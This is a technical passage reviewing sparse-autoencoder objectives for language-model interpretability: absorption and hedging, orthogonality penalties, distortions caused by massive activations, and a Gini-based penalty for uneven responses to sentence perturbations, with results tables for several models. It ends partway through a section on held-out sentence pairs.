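A Matryoshka SAE must reconstruct each activation from its first group of latents alone. Suppose the animal latent is in that group and the elephant latent is not. On elephant inputs, the first group's squared error is 1 if the animal latent fires and 2 if it doesn't, because the group then reconstructs nothing. Elephants make up 5% of inputs, so absorption adds 0.05 to the loss, which can outweigh the reduction in loss from greater sparsity.

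Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, compared four kinds of SAE, including their own, which penalizes latents with similar directions. All had an L0 of 70 and were wide, with 65,536 latents in the main experiments:

| Objective | Gemma 2 2B: explained variance | Gemma 2 2B: absorption | Llama 3 8B: explained variance | Llama 3 8B: absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.784 | 0.371 | 0.704 | 0.490 |
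| BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.220 | 0.769 | 0.148 |
| Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.015 | 0.722 | 0.022 |
| OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.095 | 0.762 | 0.070 |

Matryoshka nearly eliminated absorption, but it explained 3 to 5 percentage points less of the variance than BatchTopK and took about 50% more computation to train. The poorer reconstruction may affect the language model's predictions less than the drop in explained variance suggests. According to the forum summary *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*, replacing activations with the reconstructions gave a similar language-model loss for Matryoshka and BatchTopK.

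Matryoshka training also causes hedging, a less visible problem, because the first group of latents is in effect a very narrow SAE. In the example, the first group has no elephant latent, so its error is lowest when the animal latent includes some of the elephant direction. Chanin and colleagues describe Matryoshka training as reducing absorption but increasing hedging.

Hedging adds some of the elephant direction to the animal latent's encoder, and absorption subtracts some. Chanin and colleagues gave each group's loss its own weight so that these two errors could partly cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three child features, a weight of 0.25 on the inner group produced almost perfect latents.

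On Gemma 2 2B, they used five groups and weighted each group at 0.75 times the next larger one, giving weights of about 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1. This improved probing and reduced splitting compared with both an ordinary Matryoshka SAE and an SAE without nesting, while keeping absorption low. A single weight can't balance the errors for every feature, because the right balance depends on how often each child appears with its parent. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting also doesn't guarantee that separate training runs find the same features.

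### Penalties on similar latents

An absorbing latent contains part of another latent's direction, so the two overlap. OrtSAE penalizes this overlap. For each latent, it squares the highest cosine similarity to any other latent, then averages these squares to get the penalty. To save time, training compares each latent only with the others in a random group of 8,192.

In the animal example, the absorbing elephant latent has a cosine of 0.71 with the animal latent and a penalty of 0.5. If each feature has its own latent, the penalty is zero. In one case Korznikov and colleagues describe, a BatchTopK latent fired only on the word "Queen". Its direction was close to a sum of two OrtSAE latents, one for "Queen" and one for titles and royalty in general.

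OrtSAE cut absorption by more than half in both models in the table and lost less than one percentage point of explained variance. The Gemma Scope example suggests why some absorption remains. The "short" latent fires strongly, so a small component along the "starts with S" direction is enough for absorption. Its cosine with that direction was 0.12. If its cosine with the main latent was about the same, the penalty for that overlap would be only about 0.014. The penalty could also push apart latents for features whose directions are similar.

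Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, add the latents' activations to the penalty:

average over latents i of ρ² (‖Zᵢ‖ + ‖Zⱼ‖)

Here j is the latent most similar to i, and ρ is their cosine similarity, with negative values set to zero. The norm ‖Zᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of latent i's squared activations over a batch.

If a batch of 100 inputs has 25 animals, 5 of them elephants, then one latent per feature gives norms of √25 and √5, which add up to 7.24. With absorption, the animal latent fires 20 times at size 1 and the elephant latent 5 times at size √2, so the norms are √20 and √10, which add up to 7.63. Separate latents therefore have the lower sum of norms, but absorption has the lower L1 penalty, at 27.1 compared with 30.

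However, the sum of norms is lowest in between. If the elephant latent takes over a third of the animal feature on elephant inputs, the sum is 7.07. The norms therefore discourage absorption only above a threshold, which Jin and colleagues derive. The threshold is lower when the general feature often appears alone. It was about 10% for a typical pair in their Gemma SAE. Of the absorbing pairs they checked, 88.1% were above their own thresholds. Below the threshold, only the factor ρ² discourages absorption.

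In five training runs on Gemma 2 2B with an L0 of 100, average absorption was 0.191 for BatchTopK, 0.082 for OrtSAE, 0.066 for C²R and 0.036 for Matryoshka. Matryoshka's absorption was clearly lower than C²R's, although Jin and colleagues write that C²R had the best absorption in this test. C²R did keep the model's predictions slightly closer to the original than Matryoshka did, and matched BatchTopK.

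The difference between C²R and OrtSAE is within the uncertainty of those five runs. C²R also had less absorption in every other reported comparison of the two, including Llama 3 8B (0.041 against 0.098), so the advantage is probably real. But it may not come from the norms. C²R's latents were also less similar to one another, so the advantage may come from a stronger orthogonality penalty instead. Testing OrtSAE with a range of penalty weights would help separate these explanations. The lower similarity is not independent evidence of better features, because both penalties minimize it directly.

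BatchTopK, Matryoshka and C²R all scored 0.931 on automated interpretability, although their absorption rates differed by up to a factor of five. This makes sense because a rater who sees a sample of inputs that activate a "starts with S" latent is unlikely to notice that "short" is missing.

Rare features may benefit less from C²R. A latent that doesn't fire in a batch adds nothing to the norms, and a feature present on one input in 10,000 is absent from most batches of 2,048. Jin and colleagues found no sign that rarer letters have more absorption, but they tested a BatchTopK SAE without their penalty, so this doesn't show how well the penalty works on rare features.

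Neither penalty directly targets hedging, because both compare latents with one another, and a hedging latent mixes in a feature that has no latent of its own. If only one latent contains part of the missing elephant feature, that latent can still be at right angles to every other latent.

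## Massive activations: errors that explained variance hides

Features that occur together cause absorption and hedging, but a single direction can also distort an SAE if activations vary along it far more than along any other. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan trace two problems to such a direction: explained variance hides most of the SAE's error, and the latents that seem most important differ between training runs.

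### A few enormous values

Massive activations are extremely large values in a few entries of a few tokens' activations. They appear mostly at the first token of a text and at delimiters such as full stops. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that 99.65% of Llama 2 7B's vocabulary produces them in first position, so the token's meaning hardly matters there. After one early layer, the first token's activation points in almost the same direction for every input (*A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, 2026). In later layers, attention (the mechanism that moves information between tokens) goes mostly to the tokens with these values, as *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) showed in several models.

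Variance depends on squared distance, so a few distant points can dominate it. Suppose ordinary activations have a total variance of 1, and one token in a hundred has an activation 50 units away from the others along a single direction. The variance along that direction is about 0.01 × 0.99 × 50², or 24.75, which is 96% of the new total.

Delisle and Tan examined ten language models, mostly at the middle layer, and found that one direction accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. In GPT-2, its share fell from 97% to 4% when they left out the first token of each text. In Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, it stayed at 99.7%, so other tokens must have massive activations too.

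### Deriving the hidden error

Let w₁ be the dominant direction's share of the variance, and let U be the share of all variance that the SAE leaves unexplained. U₁ is the unexplained share along the dominant direction, and U₂ is the unexplained share of everything else. Squared errors in perpendicular directions add up, so

U = w₁U₁ + (1 − w₁)U₂

The SAEs reconstructed the dominant direction almost perfectly, and errors along it made up less than 0.3% of the total error. Dropping the first term gives

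U₂ ≈ U / (1 − w₁)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, w₁ is 0.99888, so 0.00112 of the variance lies outside the dominant direction. U is 0.00037, and dividing it by 0.00112 gives 0.33. The SAE explains 99.96% of the variance overall but leaves a third of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

| Model | Variance along the dominant direction | Unexplained overall | Unexplained outside that direction |
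|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.67% | 20.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% |

Qwen's SAEs have the highest explained variance in this table and Gemma-2-9B's have the lowest, but Qwen's are the worst at reconstructing activations outside the dominant direction. Differences in explained variance between models, or between layers of one model, can therefore mostly reflect differences in w₁.

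An SAE can still be useful when it leaves a third of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. On the same Qwen data, an SAE left 32% of this variance unexplained, while a simpler compression method, keeping the 64 largest principal-component coefficients of each activation, left 47%.

### Why TopK runs disagree

Suppose an activation is a·v, where v is the dominant direction and a is its size. One latent along v can reconstruct it. So can two latents that lean away from v on opposite sides:

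d₁ = 0.5v + 0.87u

d₂ = 0.5v − 0.87u

Here u is orthogonal to v. If both latents have size a, the u parts cancel and the sum is a·v. Another training run could replace u with a direction orthogonal to both u and v. The cosine between any latent from one run and any latent from the other would then be only 0.25. TopK limits how many latents are active but not their sizes, so all these solutions have zero loss for any k of at least 2. The random starting weights determine which solution training reaches.

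A penalty on activation size removes this freedom, because the penalty is a for the single latent along v and 2a for the tilted pair. More generally, if every latent direction has length one, the sizes of the active latents must add up to at least the length of the activation they reconstruct. The sum equals that length only when every active latent points along the activation.

The tilted pair also has an odd effect on rankings of latents by importance. Researchers often measure a latent's importance by setting it to zero and recording how much worse the language model's predictions become. If they set d₁ alone to zero, the reconstruction loses half of the dominant component and gains an error of 0.87a along u, which d₁ had been cancelling.

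To test this explanation, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each important latent's contribution that lay outside the dominant direction. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, this did 88–100% as much damage as removing the whole latent. Much of the apparent importance therefore comes from how the SAE happened to divide up the dominant direction.

### Recurrence under five objectives

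Delisle and Tan trained SAEs from several random seeds and counted a latent as recurring if another run had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. Each cell below gives the percentage for the 50 most important latents, followed by the percentage for the whole dictionary:

| Objective | GPT-2 | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 5.5 / 47 | 6 / 46 | 80.5 / 58 |
| BatchTopK | 17.5 / 43 | 33 / 56 | 72.5 / 60 |
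| JumpReLU | 11.5 / 43 | 32 / 56 | 76 / 61 |
| Gated | 11 / 41 | 47 / 28 | 79 / 57 |
| ReLU with L1 | 100 / 78 | 97 / 69 | 97 / 71 |

In GPT-2, important latents recur less often than others under every objective except ReLU with L1. One would expect them to recur more often, since the data should constrain them more. Gemma-2-2B, which has a less dominant direction, shows the expected pattern under every objective. The L1 result also held when Delisle and Tan repeated it with L0 close to 60 in every model.

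The JumpReLU row needs some care because these SAEs used thresholds set from the data and recalibrated periodically, whereas Gemma Scope learned its thresholds by gradient descent. The Gated figures are also fragile. One of the three Qwen runs failed to train properly, and on Pythia-6.9B, raising the sparsity weight from 7 to 8 increased recurrence among the top 50 from 15% to 77%.

Gated SAEs provide a check on the explanation because their L1 penalty applies to the part that decides whether a latent is active, but not to some of the parameters that set the size of its activation. When Delisle and Tan also penalized activation size, recurrence on GPT-2 rose from 11% to 98%. With a lower weight on the added penalty, recurrence was 89% when they applied it only to the parameters not covered by the original penalty, and 10% when they applied it only to the shared encoder.

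*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) found a similar ranking of objectives across whole dictionaries. On a middle layer of GPT-2, with about 60 active latents, 81% of the latents in an L1 SAE reappeared in nearly every other run, compared with 62% for JumpReLU and 52% for TopK. But the L1 SAE explained only 83% of the variance, while the other two explained 88–89%. Shrinkage is the known drawback of L1, so recurrence alone could be a poor reason to choose an L1 SAE.

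### Adding a penalty or removing the direction

Adding a small L1 term to TopK gives most of the benefit with almost no downside. On GPT-2, it raised recurrence among the 50 most important latents from 6.4% to 94.9%. L0 fell only from 64.0 to 63.5, and the unexplained share outside the dominant direction stayed at about 13.9%.

The number of latents partly aligned with the dominant direction rose from 65 to about 1,300, although the two-latent example might suggest that the SAE would settle on one. These latents still made up 73% of the top 50, but 72% of them now recurred, up from 3%. The penalty seems to have made the way latents share the direction more consistent across runs, which is more than the simple argument predicts.

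The right penalty weight may be hard to transfer between training setups. In a separate experiment on GPT-2, with ten seeds and a somewhat different setup, the same weight of 0.3 left almost no latents active. Delisle and Tan don't explain why, so anyone using this remedy should check L0 and the reconstruction as well as recurrence.

Their other remedy, called bypass, removes the dominant direction before training:

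x′ = x − (v · x)v

Here x is the activation after subtracting the average. The SAE learns to reconstruct x′, and the removed component is added back to the output afterwards because the language model relies on it. Deleting the component from Qwen altogether raised its prediction loss from 2.6 to 8.4.

In the seven models whose most important latents recurred less often than the rest, bypass raised recurrence among the top 50 from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It also reduced the error outside the dominant direction, by 33.9% in Qwen and by 0.8–4.9% in the other models. When a standard SAE encoded a token with massive activations, it used about 63 of its 64 active latents on partly aligned directions. Bypass frees those latents for other content. It stores one extra number per token, but with one latent removed to compensate, it kept 99% of the gain in Qwen and 68–80% in three other models.

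Bypass may have a blind spot of its own, because training does not push the SAE to learn a latent for whatever the removed component represents. In GPT-2, the component may represent little more than token position, since replacing it with its average at each position barely changed the model's loss. In Qwen, the same replacement raised the loss from 2.6 to 4.4, so the component carries information beyond position.

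A researcher with an existing SAE can keep the dictionary and rank only the latents whose squared cosine with the dominant direction is below 0.01. This excluded at most 4% of active latents and brought recurrence among the top 50 that remained to 77.5–96%. On GPT-2, ignoring the first token of each text when ranking raised recurrence from 5.5% to 70%. Much of the problem on GPT-2 therefore comes from how researchers pick latents from the dictionary. Reducing the hidden error still requires retraining.

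Better rankings also gave more useful latents for some edits. Delisle and Tan tried to make a model switch between "is" and "are" by copying the values of five latents from a sentence with a different subject. On Pythia-1.4B, latents from the original top 50 never succeeded. Success rose to 32% after excluding the aligned latents and to 37.5% with bypass. On GPT-2 and Qwen, success stayed below 10%. Bypass did not make sentiment, news topics or emotions noticeably easier to read from the latents. The scores of probes that used 20 latents to classify them changed by less than one percentage point on average in every model.

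### What recurrence can establish

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls identifiability, meaning that training recovers one particular dictionary, a "bare minimum" requirement. If a latent appears in only one run, researchers have little reason to treat it as a basic unit of the model.

Checking whether latents recur can also reveal a failure that automated labelling misses. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents recurred, but the automated explanations could still score well.

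A latent that doesn't recur can still be meaningful, though. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that only 30% of latents recurred between two TopK SAEs on Llama 3 8B. In SAEs on a smaller model, Paulo and Belrose found a latent for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations that had no close match in the other run. The latent's explanation predicted its activity well, so the other run had probably missed something interpretable.

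True features can also fail to recur across training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues generated activations from 100 known features, 20 of which shared a two-dimensional space. The other 80 recurred almost perfectly, but latents for those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Different runs found much the same space but divided it differently.

Agreement between runs doesn't prove correctness either, because every run could share the mixing that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found at a low L0. When Delisle and Tan raised the added L1 weight to 10 on Pythia-1.4B, they got 98% recurrence among the top 50, but L0 fell to 8 and the autoencoder left more than half of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

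Recurrence in language models therefore doesn't show which objective finds more true features. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) includes a small synthetic test with 16 features in 8 dimensions. TopK matched the true directions with an average cosine of 0.97, while a Standard SAE reached 0.63. In this test, agreement between runs closely tracked recovery of the true features. But the SAEs' width and number of active latents matched the data, which nobody can ensure for a language model.

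### Where the problem applies

Most of these results come from middle layers, where massive activations are strongest. At the final layer of Pythia-1.4B, the dominant direction carried only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top 50 latents recurred without correction. The problem also varies between models. In both Gemma models and the smallest Pythia model, the top 50 latents recurred at least as often as the rest.

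The texts were also short, at no more than 128 tokens each, so first tokens were unusually common. For a public SAE on Pythia-160M, the error outside the dominant direction was about 8 times the reported error with 128-token contexts, but only 1.5 times with 2,049-token contexts.

Many public SAEs avoid most of the gap because their developers normalize activations or leave out unusual tokens. The median ratio between the two errors was at most 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, but 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2. For Qwen Scope it was 99 on all tokens, and removing the 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths lowered it to about 1.03 at the early and middle layers. If an SAE's developers left out unusual tokens, a user who runs it on every token could get much worse reconstructions than they did.

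Bypass does little to improve recurrence across the whole dictionary, which stayed between 44% and 68%. Limited data may partly explain this, since Delisle and Tan used 5 million activations per model and sampled each activation about 16 times. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. Under a strict matching rule, 2% of latents matched that SAE's after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. More data probably won't remove the disagreement completely, since about 8% of TopK latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments still reappeared in almost no other run after 10 billion training tokens.

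## A penalty on uneven responses, compared with JumpReLU and description length

In *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in August 2026, Balogh added a loss term that, unlike the objectives so far, compares an SAE's codes for pairs of sentences that differ by one kind of change, such as "the patient received 3 doses" and "the patient received 8 doses". The term penalizes an SAE whose code changes much more for some of these pairs than for others.

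### A check digit that misses a swap

The idea comes from check digits, which let a computer detect a mistyped number. The US identifier for healthcare providers uses a rule that doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds the results to the remaining digits. Under this rule, a doubled 0 stays 0, and a doubled 9 becomes 18 and then 9 again. The digits 0 and 9 therefore add 9 to the total in either order, so a clerk who types 90 instead of 09 gets no warning.

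In *Supplementary Material for*, a proposal on Hungary's patient number, Balogh simulated 8,000 swaps of neighbouring digits. The existing check digit caught 88.2% of them, and one computed with a different kind of arithmetic caught all 8,000. Both are single digits, so the improvement came from how the digit is computed. Balogh argues that an SAE can similarly have enough latents to represent a distinction but arrange them so that the code barely reflects it.

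The condition that an encoding should meet is called symmetry matching:

Stab(G, F) ∩ E = {e}

G is the set of possible changes to an input, and F is the encoding, which can be a check digit or an SAE's encoder. The stabiliser, Stab(G, F), contains the changes that leave the code the same. E contains the changes that matter for the task, and e is the change that does nothing. The condition holds if e is the only change in both Stab(G, F) and E, so every other change in E alters the code.

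A computer can test this for a check digit by going through every case. For an SAE, exact equality is too strict, because a code that moves by a millionth is hardly more useful than one that doesn't move. The stabiliser also contains only changes that leave the code the same on every input considered. Swapping the fourth and fifth digits of a provider number leaves the check digit the same when they are 0 and 9, but not when they are 3 and 4. Balogh therefore measures how far the code moves for each pair of sentences separately.

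### Measuring strength and evenness

If the two sentences of a pair have codes z and z′, the response is

D = ‖z′ − z‖ / (‖z‖ + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the first sentence activates two latents, at 3 and 4, so its code has length 5. If the second sentence activates the same two latents equally and a third at 0.5, the code has moved by 0.5 and D is 0.1.

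A perturbation family is a set of pairs that share one kind of change, such as negation. The lower tail, L20, is the average response over the fifth of the pairs with the weakest responses, or 10 pairs in a family of 50. It is the number most directly relevant to blind spots. Because D is a ratio, it can rise just because the codes have become shorter, so Balogh also reports the lower tail of the plain distance ‖z′ − z‖.

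The penalty uses a different number, V_Gini. This is the Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, applied to the K responses in a family:

V_Gini = (sum of |Dᵢ − Dⱼ| over all i and j) / (2K²D̄)

where D̄ is the average response. With the responses sorted from smallest, D₍₁₎, to largest, D₍K₎, the same quantity is

V_Gini = 2 × (sum of i × D₍ᵢ₎) / (K × sum of D₍ᵢ₎) − (K + 1)/K

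The two forms agree because the response ranked i is larger than i − 1 others and smaller than the remaining K − i. Training uses the sorted form, which needs one sort instead of K² comparisons.

Four responses of 0.02, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.18 average 0.10. The six differences between them add up to 0.48, or 0.96 when each pair counts in both directions. Dividing by 2 × 16 × 0.10 = 3.2 gives 0.30. In the sorted form, the weighted sum is 0.02 + 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.72 = 1.24, and 2.48/1.6 − 1.25 is again 0.30.

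Four responses of 0.02 have a V_Gini of 0, the best possible value, even though the weakest response is no stronger than before and the other three are much weaker. Multiplying every response by the same number leaves V_Gini unchanged. Because V_Gini measures only how even the responses are, not how strong, a low value means little without L20.

### The loss and the training steps

The full loss of the V-regularised SAE is

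‖x − x̂‖² + λ₁‖z‖₁ + λ₂V̄

The first two terms are those of a Standard SAE, and V̄ is the average V_Gini over the families used in that step. Balogh set λ₁ to 0.001 and, in the main runs, λ₂ to 0.1.

Before training, the language model processes every sentence once, and a cache stores the activation at the last real token. A fixed position would not work for all models, because Gemma's short inputs have padding on the left and the chosen position could fall on it. Balogh traced an apparent floor under Gemma's V_Gini to exactly this mistake. Each training step then works as follows:

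1. The SAE encodes and reconstructs a batch of 64 ordinary activations, which gives the first two terms.
2. The training script draws three families, and eight stored pairs from each.
3. The SAE encodes both activations of every pair. The script computes the eight responses in each family, sorts them and works out V_Gini.
4. The script averages the three values, adds λ₂ times the result to the loss, and updates the SAE.

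This repeats for 5,000 steps without changing the language model. With six families of 50 pairs, each stored pair would come up about 400 times.

Sorting only changes the order of the responses, so the gradient can pass back through it to the pair that each response came from. If S is the sum of the responses, the slope of V_Gini with respect to the response ranked r is

2r/(KS) − 2 × (sum of i × D₍ᵢ₎)/(KS²)

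For the four responses above, the slopes are about −2.6, −1.4, −0.1 and +1.1. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so it raises the three lower responses and reduces the highest. The two middle responses are equal, but their slopes differ because the sort has to put one of them first.

The slopes in this example add up to −3, so if training could adjust each response independently, a small step would raise the average response as well as even out the family. This holds for any uneven family, because the slopes always add up to −V_Gini/D̄. In a real SAE, the responses all share an encoder, so changing one changes others, and a higher average is likely but not guaranteed.

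The new term depends only on the codes. It trains the encoder, while the decoder directions adapt through the reconstruction term.

### Why losses for single activations leave responses uneven

Rajamanoharan and colleagues define JumpReLU's loss for one activation at a time, and *Interpretability as Compression* counts the bits in one activation's code. Neither formula compares one activation with another, so neither directly penalizes uneven responses.

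These objectives do indirectly encourage an SAE to distinguish two sentences, because confusing them increases the reconstruction error. Suppose two activations of length 1 are 0.02 apart. If the SAE gives both the same code, its best reconstruction is their midpoint, for a squared error of 0.0001 each. If they are 0.10 apart, the error is 0.0025, which is 25 times as large. The incentive to encode a change therefore grows with the square of its size in the activation, while JumpReLU's penalty for one more active latent stays the same.

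Such an SAE would probably register large changes well and small ones poorly. This applies equally to a harmless typo and a tenfold change in dose, because the loss doesn't measure which of the two matters.

### The head-to-head

Balogh compared the objectives on middle or late layers of GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 3B. Every SAE had 4,096 latents, which is more than five times the dimension of GPT-2 small's activations but only about twice that of the other two models. The description-length SAE (MDL) is a ReLU SAE trained with a description-length penalty in its loss, rather than an SAE selected after training for its short description length.

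Six families have 50 sentence pairs each:

| Family | Example of the change |
|---|---|
| Semantic substitution | "cat" to "dog" |
| Typo | "hospital" to "hopsital" |
| Negation | "is safe" to "is not safe" |
| Synonym | "big" to "large" |
| Number swap | "3 doses" to "8 doses" |
| Word order | "the black cat" to "the cat black" |

Ten medical families have 30 pairs each and cover changes such as "left knee" to "right knee", "mild" to "severe" and "500 mg" to "500 g". The sixteen families contain 600 pairs in total.

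For the main comparison, Balogh trained every objective from three random seeds and evaluated it on all sixteen families. The table gives the average difference from a Standard SAE:

| Model | Objective | Lower tail of D | Lower tail of plain distance | V_Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | JumpReLU | −0.0001 | +0.05 | −0.0009 |
| | MDL | −0.0003 | +0.03 | +0.0001 |
| | V-regularised | +0.0562 | +5.36 | −0.2919 |
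| Gemma 2 | JumpReLU | −0.0005 | +0.18 | −0.0001 |
| | MDL | −0.0006 | +0.11 | −0.0001 |
| | V-regularised | +0.1301 | +10.35 | −0.2322 |
| Qwen 2.5 | JumpReLU | −0.0005 | +0.15 | +0.0001 |
| | MDL | −0.0007 | +0.09 | +0.0003 |
| | V-regularised | +0.1316 | +2.47 | −0.2432 |

JumpReLU and MDL changed the lower tail of D and V_Gini by less than 0.001 on every model. The V-regularised SAE raised the lower tail in all sixteen families on all three models, and the standard deviation of the gains across seeds was at most 0.004.

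The plain distance rose slightly under JumpReLU and MDL while the relative response fell slightly. Their codes probably had slightly larger norms overall, which would be natural for JumpReLU because it doesn't shrink its latents.

With the penalty, no pairs on GPT-2 or Qwen had a response below the Standard SAE's 20th percentile; on Gemma, 5.5% did.

Balogh found that 250 of the 600 pairs shared a sentence template with another pair, so a few templates could in principle have produced the whole result. The gain in the lower tail persisted on every model when any one of the 424 templates was removed. When any one family was removed, the average gain was still at least 0.052 on GPT-2, 0.115 on Gemma and 0.114 on Qwen.

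Only the V-regularised SAEs were trained on these sixteen families, so their better V_Gini scores are unsurprising. Their gain in the lower tail is more informative because the loss doesn't include that measure. The near-zero changes for JumpReLU and MDL fit the argument about single activations, although 5,000 steps may be too few for JumpReLU's thresholds to settle.

### What it cost in reconstruction

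One run of each objective gave these mean squared errors, with the approximate L0 in brackets:

| Objective | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0034 (1,442) | 0.0130 (295) | 0.0052 (705) |
| JumpReLU | 0.0035 (1,364) | 0.0222 (397) | 0.0020 (836) |
| MDL | 0.0065 (1,380) | 0.0250 (311) | 0.0038 (1,016) |
| V-regularised | 0.0069 (1,409) | 0.0119 (385) | 0.0104 (664) |

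The penalty roughly doubled the error on GPT-2 and Qwen but slightly reduced it on Gemma. The other objectives also differ by factors of two or more, in no consistent order, and their L0 values don't match, so this table is a poor basis for ranking the objectives by reconstruction. On GPT-2, every SAE had more active latents than the activation has dimensions, so these codes are sparse only relative to the width of the dictionary.

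In the runs with three seeds, Balogh measured the error on ordinary web text as a share of the size of the activations. Adding the penalty changed this share by less than 0.001 on every model, but even a change that small could double the error if it was tiny to begin with. In a separate experiment, SAEs on GPT-2 explained 99.97% of the variance with or without the penalty. However, GPT-2's activations have one dominant direction, so this figure could miss a real loss in the other directions.

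### Testing for uniform suppression

An SAE could reach a low V_Gini by making every response equally weak. To check for this, Balogh compared the average response in each family without and with the penalty:

| Family | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.073 → 0.115 | 0.342 → 0.614 | 0.379 → 0.507 |
| Typo | 0.067 → 0.081 | 0.212 → 0.676 | 0.245 → 0.289 |
| Synonym | 0.043 → 0.050 | 0.142 → 0.215 | 0.199 → 0.213 |
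| Number swap | 0.021 → 0.023 | 0.093 → 0.236 | 0.111 → 0.134 |
| Semantic substitution | 0.045 → 0.045 | 0.215 → 0.257 | 0.269 → 0.290 |
| Word order | 0.043 → 0.057 | 0.224 → 0.291 | 0.302 → 0.358 |

The average rose in 17 of the 18 cases and stayed the same in the other, which rules out uniform suppression here. The rise is also expected from the slopes of V_Gini.

The table also shows an imbalance between families. In the Standard SAEs, replacing a word with a synonym moved the code about one and a half to two times as far as changing a number. The penalty does not address this because V_Gini compares pairs only within a family. With the penalty, synonym swaps still moved the code more than number swaps did on GPT-2 and Qwen. On GPT-2, the responses to number swaps had become fairly even, with a V_Gini of 0.034, but they averaged only 0.023.

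A response may also be weak simply because the activation itself hardly changes between two sentences. Balogh therefore defined the gain as D divided by the relative change in the activation, and trained a variant of the SAE that evens out gains instead of responses. This variant brought the V_Gini of the gains to 0.000, after rounding, in all six original families on all three models. Its responses remained about as uneven as those of a Standard SAE, and more uneven in some families.

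An SAE generally can't even out both responses and gains. Suppose the activation changes by 2% in one pair and by 10% in another. If the code changes by 10% in both, the responses are equal but the gains are 5 and 1. Equal gains of 2 would mean responses of 4% and 20%. Consistent with this, the ordinary penalty reduced the lower tail of the gains on every model, by between 0.11 and 0.16. Evening out responses amplifies changes that the language model represents faintly, which is useful if those changes matter, while evening out gains keeps differences between sentences in the code closer to proportional to those in the language model's activations.

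### Training on one family or on all of them

Balogh also trained SAEs with the penalty applied to only one family each. Each SAE evened out the responses in its own family but left those in the other five largely unchanged. Learning to respond evenly to negation therefore does not teach an SAE to respond evenly to changes in general.

The cleanest test of the penalty compares two SAEs that started from the same weights and saw the same batches in the same order. They differed only in that one had the penalty on negation, with λ₂ at 0.2. On GPT-2, V_Gini for negation was 0.233 without the penalty and 0.0009 with it. On Qwen, it was 0.113 without the penalty and 0.0008 with it.

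Training on several families at once could fail if evening out one family made another less even. Balogh tested this by applying the penalty to all six original families together. The average V_Gini over the six fell from between about 0.2 and 0.3 in the Standard SAEs to 0.028 on GPT-2, 0.0003 on Gemma and 0.001 on Qwen. Such low values aren't guaranteed, since the Gemma SAE in the single-run comparison of objectives still had a V_Gini of 0.156 for number swaps and 0.290 for semantic substitutions.

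Balogh had designed an SAE with several parallel encoders in case some families conflicted. The encoders share the 4,096 latents, and each is trained on its own families. Tests with two, three and six encoders showed that this was unnecessary, because one encoder could already bring all six families close to zero.

The largest joint runs applied the penalty to all sixteen families at every step, with λ₂ at 0.2 and 7,500 steps. They covered GPT-2 and Qwen only:

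| Families | GPT-2: Standard | GPT-2: V-regularised | Qwen 2.5: Standard | Qwen 2.5: V-regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six original | 0.302 | 0.006 | 0.218 | 0.000 |
| Ten medical | 0.322 | 0.000 | 0.251 | 0.000 |
| All sixteen | 0.314 | 0.002 | 0.239 | 0.000 |

Changes of severity, the least even of the medical families on GPT-2, went from 0.428 to 0.000 (a rounded value, so the responses may not have been exactly equal). The only family still above 0.005 was semantic substitution on GPT-2, at 0.035. The six original families came out more even on GPT-2 than in the run with only those six, at 0.006 compared with 0.028. The larger penalty weight and longer training may explain this, so it doesn't show that adding families helps.

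The training loss included all ten medical families. Each has only 30 pairs, and the evaluation used 30 pairs per family, so it measured V_Gini on sentences the SAE had trained on. Balogh presents the results as generalization because these families played no part in designing the measure or the training method. The low values show that one SAE can satisfy the penalty on sixteen families at once, but they don't show how it performs on unseen families. Balogh ran a separate audit for those.

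## Does evening out responses make the missed distinctions usable?

A code that moves further when "safe" becomes "not safe" is useful only if someone reading the code can tell the two sentences apart. V_Gini and the lower tail measure only distance, so Balogh also tested the V-regularised SAEs on new sentence pairs, on radiology reports and with probes. The relative response rose almost everywhere, but probes seldom performed better on the new codes than on the old ones, and several performed worse.

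### Sentence pairs from outside the training set

The broadest test drew on a pool of 100 families with 30 pairs each, 84 of which played no part in training. Six of the 84 were exact duplicates of other families, and seven negation families shared their weakest pairs, so Balogh dropped the duplicates and counted the seven as one. Of the remaining 72, 54 repeat a kind of change from training in new sentences, and 18 have a new kind, such as giving a drug by a different route. The table shows the average gain in the lower tail over a Standard SAE:

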